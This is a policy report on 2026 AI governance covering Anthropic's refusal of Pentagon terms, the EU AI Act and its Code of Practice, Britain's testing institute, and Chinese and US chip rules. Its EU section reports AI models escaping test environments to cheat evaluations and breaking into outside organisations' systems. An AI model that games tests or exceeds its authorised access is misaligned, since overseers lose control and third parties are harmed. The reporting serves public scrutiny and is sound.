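Unlike most company statements about AI safety, this refusal was expensive. Anthropic knew the likely consequences in advance, because Hegseth had spelled out nearly all of them at the meeting on 24 February. The company had an agreement worth up to $200 million at stake. It later told Lin's court that if the measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50–100%, and that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the measures.

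The actual losses were probably smaller, since Lin's injunction in March restored most of Anthropic's position. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had grown. That growth matters for damages, but less for the company's intentions, which depend on what it expected when it refused. Anthropic could not have counted on winning an injunction, though it may have hoped that Hegseth was bluffing.

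Anthropic could also expect to gain from refusing, because a reputation for keeping its limits could attract customers and staff. The company had presented itself for years as the careful developer. Amodei's January essay had called for "bright red lines" on these two uses, so accepting the Pentagon's terms a few weeks later would have been embarrassing. In the CSET brief's terms, he had tied the company's hands. His public promise helped make the refusal likely and was itself a sign that he meant it.

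Even so, a company that cared only about appearances would probably have looked for a way to sign. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". This is a competitor's judgement, not evidence of what OpenAI intended. But Anthropic could have accepted a similar deal and avoided the losses. Its refusal is much more likely if its leaders cared about the two limits than if they did not.

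Anthropic's refusal is evidence about the limits it defended, not about its view of military work in general. It had already agreed to offensive cyber operations, and it objected to autonomous weapons because current models are unreliable, so it might accept them later. Michael said the company's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon phoned for permission, which he regarded as a veto over operations. The refusal also does not show that Anthropic will keep its other promises, since it loosened some of its own safety commitments in the same month.

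## The European Union: a binding law, a negotiated code and delayed deadlines

The European Union already had a law on frontier models in 2026, while the US Congress had still passed none. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine frontier developers that break it. Six days before the fining power began, an amendment postponed other large parts of the act. Companies and the US government had been pressing for looser rules, so the delay raised the question of whether the EU had given in.

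### What the act requires of frontier models

The act calls a frontier model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities, such as harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. The act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can revise the criteria as the technology develops.

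The main duties, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, require the developer to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attacks by testers;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

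The act goes further than California's SB 53 because it requires developers to reduce the risks, not just follow their own safety plans, but it sets no maximum level of risk for a model.

The penalties are also much larger than California's, which have a maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

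The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties a year later, so until then a developer could ignore the law without risking a fine from the Commission.

### How the Code of Practice changed

Article 55 is too general to specify which tests an engineer should run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another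 adequate way of meeting them.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code over about ten months, with comments from roughly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. The developers also had their own workshops with the lead drafters. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. It did, but the drafters also needed the companies to explain how they test their models. The drafts are better evidence of what the companies gained from that access.

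The Code's first draft, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final Code requires every signatory of the safety chapter to assess the first four. Signatories must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which ones matter. Dropping discrimination brought the list closer to the risks that companies already covered in their safety frameworks. Dropping automated research probably did little to reduce the leading developers' work, since several already tracked that risk.

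The companies gained less on outside evaluation. Google publicly objected to compulsory third-party testing in February 2025, but the final Code requires independent evaluation. It exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The EU's drafters used the second exception to deal with a shortage of evaluators, while California's legislators removed the audits.

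The Code also gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including thefts of model weights that developers would not have to report under SB 53.

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The large Chinese developers were not on the initial list.

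Signing the code was weak evidence that a company cared about safety, because the law applied whether or not it signed, and the Commission had promised signatories some leniency in the first year. Meta's refusal is more informative, since Meta could expect closer scrutiny as a result. It may have had a sincere legal objection, or it may have wanted to avoid particular duties, such as outside evaluation. Simple hostility to regulation does not easily explain xAI's choice, because xAI accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety duties.

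### What the omnibus delayed and what it left alone

The amendment began as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025. (An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.) The proposal mainly concerned "high-risk" AI, a category that depends on a system's purpose rather than its capability. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, but a frontier model is not unless someone uses it for such a purpose.

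The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made these changes, among others:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
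| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No explicit ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity | Yes | Removed |
| Duties for frontier models | From 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for frontier developers | From 2 August 2026 | No change |

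The loss of the approval power is the only change in the table that directly affects the rules for frontier models. The Commission can no longer give the Code general legal force, though it must still publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. The stated reason is that codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The change was a small gain for companies that had refused to sign.

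The omnibus also gave the AI Office more power. The office now has sole responsibility for supervising most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National regulators would otherwise have supervised many of these products. The office can inspect the premises of the companies responsible for them, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission would have had little reason to give itself these powers if it only wanted to please the largest American developers, although companies may prefer one regulator to twenty-seven.

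The EU gave two kinds of reason for the changes. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum linked the proposal to a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. The final law attributes the new dates to practical delays, since the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late. The European Parliament's announcement of the deal, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, also attributed the delay to missing standards.

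Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the proposal before adopting it. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the new dates. Legislators instead made those dates the fixed start. They also kept, in a weaker form, companies' duty to support their staff's knowledge of AI, which the Commission would have replaced with encouragement from governments. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but disagreed about how the act should fit with existing product-safety law, so the delay was over machines and other products rather than frontier models.

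### Who asked for a delay

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the lobbying spending that the digital industry reported in the EU's transparency register and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Like American lobbying filings, the entries don't show what a company wanted, and much of the money went on lobbying over other laws, such as those on online platforms. Public letters and speeches show more clearly what companies wanted.

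In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman promptly ruled out any pause. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Mistral signed the Code within days of asking for the pause, so signing didn't mean a company was happy with the timetable.

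Some governments also wanted more time. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany backed a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission had clearly drafted its proposal by then, but it published knowing that the EU's two largest economies would support a delay.

The US government objected to European regulation more broadly. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI. That April the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

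### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's new powers included demanding documents, evaluating models and requesting access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff. The omnibus promises the office "adequate resources", but only within the EU's normal budget procedure, so whether it gets them depends on future budgets.

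The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had avoided informal talks with the office or had not published the required summaries of their training data.

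Officials soon had specific incidents to ask about. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

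In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that these requests concerned incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had apparently found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Officials who only wanted to look active could have accepted those disclosures and announced that the companies were cooperating.

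It is unclear whether the act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", which suggests that it does. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. On a strict reading, a company might not have to report the escape of an unreleased model under Article 55, but would have to report the same escape if it happened after release. The answer may differ between the two OpenAI models if Sol was already on sale in Europe when it escaped.

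The problem extends beyond two companies. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission maintains that the existing act gives it the tools it needs. If its lawyers conclude otherwise, it will have to ask Parliament and the Council for an amendment.

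No fine, restriction or recall under the frontier rules appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation that could end in a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, so the lack of a penalty is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose one. The requests carry little risk for the Commission. A large fine on an American developer would be much stronger evidence that it intends to enforce the rules, because Trump could respond with tariffs.

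### Why some duties moved and others stayed

Missing standards would explain why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but not the frontier rules, for which companies already had the Code. If the EU had been yielding to US pressure, the frontier rules would likely have been among the first it delayed, since most of the developers they cover are American.

The delay alone doesn't distinguish between the standards explanation and the American one. Keeping the frontier duties would also mean little by itself, because legislators usually leave a two-year-old law as it is. But once they had reopened the act, they could easily have changed those duties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of delaying the high-risk rules was 0.8 under either explanation, and that the probability of then leaving the frontier duties alone was 0.9 under the standards explanation and 0.3 under the American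 one. The two decisions together would be three times as likely under the standards explanation, so an observer who started with even odds would now give it 75%.

The figure of 0.3 may be too low. The frontier duties had already begun to apply, and most of the leading American developers had signed the Code, so they had less reason to fight for a suspension. The US government also had complaints about other European laws, including the rules for online platforms. American pressure could have made the Commission more willing to loosen its rules in general without determining which rules it loosened.

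Missing standards explain the new dates well, which fits the Commission's original plan to start the duties only once standards were ready. They don't explain the weaker duty on staff knowledge or the omnibus's lighter paperwork for medium-sized companies. The Commission said openly that it wanted to reduce burdens, so these changes are better evidence that competitiveness was a real motive than that officials were hiding one. Member states were also partly to blame for the delay, because they were responsible for setting up the national authorities whose absence helped to justify it.

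Pressure from European business fits the pattern of delays better than pressure from Washington does. The delayed rules mostly affect banks, employers, manufacturers and other businesses that sell or use AI in Europe, and their representatives had asked for a pause. They got much of what they wanted on high-risk AI, but the timetable for frontier models did not change. Legislators did not exempt Mistral, which must meet the same duties as other developers for any model above the threshold. Still, strict rules for frontier models may be politically easy for the EU because few European companies train them.

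The first group of high-risk duties is due to start in December 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, missing standards can't explain the new delay.

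## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without a law

Britain set up a government body in 2023 to test frontier models, before the EU's AI Act was in force. The country has never passed a law requiring developers to submit to those tests. In 2026 the prime minister warned that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point, and six days later his business secretary argued against making the tests compulsory.

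### One institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million earlier that year. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, calls AISI the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. AISI mainly tests models for dangerous capabilities before and after their release.

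Labour won the 2024 election, and in February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and leave aside bias and free speech. This narrowed the institute's remit but kept severe risks within it.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the science and technology department in his first week (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). AISI moved to a new office serving the prime minister and Cabinet. The business department, under Jonathan Reynolds, took over responsibility for frontier technologies and AI adoption across the economy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend Cabinet, though Ball questions how much of this he oversees.

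None of these governments gave AISI legal powers. It cannot demand a model or delay a release.

### The bill Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they had delayed it again to prepare a broader one. Rough found that they had still not introduced the bill by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make AI safety regulations, but that power is aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it.

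Officials had reportedly been working on compulsory testing before Burnham took office, and the work stopped when the government changed. Burnham may have dropped the idea, or it may have got lost when he broke up the department. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

That autumn ministers left their options open. A government spokesperson said "we should not assume" that existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Both statements would be true whether or not the government ever produced a bill, so they reveal very little about its plans.

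Narayan was more definite at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is probably not committing a crime. The argument also misses most of the problem, because copyright limits on training in Britain do little about a model that a company trains in California and sells to British customers.

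### Access stopped without a law

AISI depends on developers agreeing to share their models. This started slowly in 2024 but seemed to be working by May 2026. According to Westminster Brief, the government told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including on Anthropic's Mythos.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get the two companies' newest models either. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review them first, "because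 they're American companies". If officials in Washington were already asking for this in early September, it may also explain why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites Telegraph reports that the White House had reversed its position by 11 October. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Any such test of Mythos 5.1 came too late to affect its release.

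In December a Foreign Office minister said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". That is true of the institute's work in general, but his written answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), does not mention that another government had recently stopped some of the tests.

### Ten gaps in the framework

In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more detailed report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of that committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as an opposition attack.

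The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee found ten gaps in the British framework. The table lists each gap with the closest thing the government offered in its October package or in Burnham's announcement of 30 November.

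| Gap | Closest government measure |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion |
| No legal power to get access to models | None; AISI offers to evaluate models |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A proposed international principle, and support for British verification firms |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | A proposed international principle that humans stay in control |
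| No proof of safety before release | A request that companies hold back systems they cannot control |
| No compulsory incident reports | Possible reporting rules under a cybersecurity bill |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | None |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A proposed principle that AI should be kept from bad actors |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
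| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None; a request that companies listen to their scientists |

Closing the seventh gap would mean giving a regulator the power to stop a model. The committee suggested that Britain might need to combine five approaches: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

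On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee about the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to that evidence and described how they work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

MPs on the committee later asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had removed parts of the published version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".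 The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and a company that cared about slowing the race would have a reason to keep such details from its competitors. That is a reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify withholding them from MPs who promise confidentiality. The exchange also supports the committee's point about voluntary cooperation, because Anthropic alone decided what Parliament could read, even though it had let METR see its internal data.

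### October's measures and the Manchester Compact

The October package, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was mostly about protecting Britain from AI systems built elsewhere. The government would extend two pilot schemes that had used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in official computer systems. It would also prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents and consider how organisations should report accidents and near misses. Narayan warned that a major cyberattack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). He also said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

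The legislation he had in mind was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and extends them to data centres. The government would explore adding protections against AI systems that escape human oversight. As ministers have described it, the bill would require a hospital to report a serious attack within 24 hours. If an AI model carried out the attack, the bill would place no new duty on the developer to let AISI test its next model.

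On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted to "draw a line in the sand". He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the national cybersecurity centre in November than in the previous six months combined. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

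Burnham's answer was international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
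- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and told MPs that some people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed. The first three principles cover much the same ground as the gaps the earlier committee identified, but that committee wanted Parliament to impose duties, while Burnham asked other governments to agree to principles and companies to be transparent.

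### Reynolds on losing access

In a BBC interview on 6 December, reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds said that legislating might have meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counterproductive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that addressing AI risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

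"Access" could mean two things here, and the evidence is different for each. British businesses and hospitals might be unable to buy the newest models, or AISI might lose its early look at them. Officials fear a new regulator would cause the second, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

The EU is the closest comparison for customers, and companies have sometimes kept products out of it because of its laws. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming models that handle both images and text there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was about data protection, not the AI Act. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora that December, it left out both the EU and Britain for more than two months, although Britain had no AI law.

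Since the EU's duties on frontier developers began in August 2025, most of the leading American companies have signed its code, and none appears to have withdrawn its main models because of the act. This counts against Reynolds's fear, though not decisively. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a company would give up much less by leaving Britain. The EU could not fine frontier developers until August 2026. It also doesn't require them to give every model to a government tester before release, the kind of rule Reynolds argued against.

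The more serious interruptions have come from Washington. In June the US export directive cut British users off from Fable 5 for 18 days, and in September the White House delayed AISI's tests. Neither was a response to British legislation. Both events show that Britain depends on the United States, but not that a law would make it more dependent. They also weaken the case for relying on goodwill, because voluntary access failed when an American official objected. A law might not have helped in September either, since a company given conflicting British and American orders would probably obey the American one.

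AISI's early access is the stronger part of the argument. Companies share unreleased models partly because the institute's experts find problems for them, and companies may be less open with a body that could use the results to punish them. That is a reason to keep AISI separate from any regulator, though a regulator that relied on AISI's findings could also make companies less open. No company appears to have said publicly that it would stop working with AISI if testing became compulsory. Anthropic has argued that governments, at least in the United States, should have the legal power to block unsafe releases.

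Reynolds also said it would be just as bad for a country to have rules but no AI companies as to have the companies but no rules. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledged, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic has a head of UK and Ireland. Britain therefore has companies to regulate, even if it cannot control what developers do in San Francisco.

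### What the access argument leaves unexplained

The access argument explains some of the gaps the committee identified much better than others. A company might hold back a model to avoid a compulsory test or a British power to stop its release, but it is hard to see why it would do so over whistleblower protections or a duty to report serious incidents. California already imposes both on the same large developers, and they sell their models there. If access were the government's only worry, it could have proposed those two measures for developers without much risk.

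A desire to attract investment would explain the omission. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, Narayan's reply focused on growth and a package of reforms and investments, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). The government announced AISI's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball in July that she expected Reynolds to spend his time looking for inward investment. Seeking investment is a business secretary's job under any government, so Reynolds's caution may reflect his department's priorities more than Burnham's.

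Links between the government and the industry add to the suspicion. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The chair of the Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The committee chair did not suggest in the letter that Clifford influenced the decision on a bill, and Labour had been postponing one long before he took the job.

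Some of the government's conduct does not fit the investment explanation well. Bringing data centres under stricter security rules adds costs to the kind of project ministers want to attract. The committee also disputed that safety and growth conflict, arguing that people will not adopt AI they distrust and that Britain could earn money by selling its testing expertise abroad.

Burnham may prefer rules that all countries share. Frontier models cross borders, and a rule that only Britain enforced would leave most of the danger in place. But Labour's manifesto did not make its promise conditional on a treaty, and Starmer's government declined to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit. Burnham leads a different government and may take a different view. He could also commit Britain to its own principles without putting it ahead of other countries, because Parliament could pass a law now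 with duties that start only when others adopt similar ones.

All three motives probably played some part. Dependence on American developers best explains the resistance to compulsory testing, while investment or a lack of urgency better explains why milder duties are missing too. The reasons given for the lack of a bill also changed over time, which makes it less likely that access was decisive from the start. The Guardian attributed it in 2025 to a wish to stay close to Trump, Narayan cited copyright in the autumn of 2026, and Reynolds cited access that December. Different ministers may have had different reasons.

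### What the money shows

Burnham's office said the latest Budget allocated £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £700 million total covers more than testing, and the announcement did not give AISI's share.

Even so, the institute's survival is better evidence of concern than any of the speeches. Three prime ministers from two parties kept paying for AISI, and the third moved it into his own office. A government that only wanted to look worried could have let it shrink after the Bletchley summit. In the CSET brief's terms, these are installment costs, which each new government could have stopped paying. The spending is weaker evidence of why they were concerned, because ministers would want a good testing institute whether they feared a catastrophe or wanted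 influence in Washington or a British AI assurance industry.

The government also gained knowledge of frontier AI for its money, but not control over it. According to Constantin, AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Ministers can warn hospitals and banks about such a result and ask OpenAI to add safeguards. If OpenAI refused, no British law on frontier AI would let ministers keep the tools off the market.

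## China's AI rules and US chip controls

Chinese officials, unlike British ministers, have had the power to keep a public chatbot off the market since August 2023. They use it mainly to control what chatbots tell people. The United States can't regulate Chinese developers, but since 2022 it has tried to limit their computing power. Each government studies the other's rules for signs of what the other government plans to do with advanced AI.

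### What China's binding rules cover

A company generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules require companies to uphold "core socialist values," and they prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state.

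A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. Some of the permitted questions are about Chinese politics and history. The standard's main risk categories cover political content, discrimination, commercial violations, other people's rights and accuracy.

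The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese company can therefore train a model with dangerous hacking skills and use it internally without registering it. Still, the system gives officials a checkpoint before release, which they could use to test for severe risks.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made content with both a visible mark and one in the file's metadata. The rule is aimed at fraud and misinformation. The EU has a similar requirement, so the rule alone isn't a sign of censorship.

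The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to addressing frontier risk. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, algorithms and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. But it does not specifically require developers to test for severe risks.

### The texts on severe risk

China's clearest official statements about severe risk are in non-binding documents. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape human control, as well as more ordinary problems such as biased data.

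China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan. Safety is one of the Chinese plan's thirteen points. Much of the rest concerns infrastructure, open-source technology and help for developing countries, and the plan gives the United Nations a central role.

| Text | Binding on developers? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Yes | What public chatbots tell people |
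| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Telling AI-made content from real content |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Sets no specific duties | Promoting AI and supervising its risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | No | A wide range of risks, including severe ones |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | No | Development and international cooperation |

Registration takes companies time and money, and officials have to run it, so the requirement is credible evidence that the government cares about controlling information. The framework is better evidence that Chinese experts take loss of control seriously than that the government will sacrifice much to prevent it.

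A general AI law could turn some of the framework into legal duties, but China still doesn't seem to have one. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, CGTN (2026) reported. The State Council went further in May, planning to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the official summary of both bodies' plans, lists no AI law.

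The delay is only weak evidence that officials don't care, because Chinese agencies can issue binding rules without waiting for the legislature. But they have issued such rules only for chatbots and labels, not for severe risks.

In November 2026, China's legislature ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China had proposed the body in 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Hosting it would give China influence over international AI rules whether or not the organisation made AI safer.

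### Seven decisions on chips

American chip policy has changed direction several times since January 2025.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule plans licences for advanced chips worldwide, and for some model weights | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors but let trusted countries buy chips |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China its H20 chip | The chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers |
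| May 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | The rule would burden companies and damage relations with allies |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, and Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue | Keep Chinese developers using American technology |
| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Allow sales under security conditions |
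| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | The requirement dates from 2023 and still applies |
| November 2026 | New rule on remote access to chips | Stop Chinese companies from renting what they cannot buy |

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions on H200 sales to China included independent testing in the United States, proof that American buyers had enough supply, and safeguards against remote access by unauthorized users. The chips also had to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on them.

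The May guidance left a large gap. As Greenberg Traurig explained, it covered chips bound for any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operated. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer, who would not own or import them.

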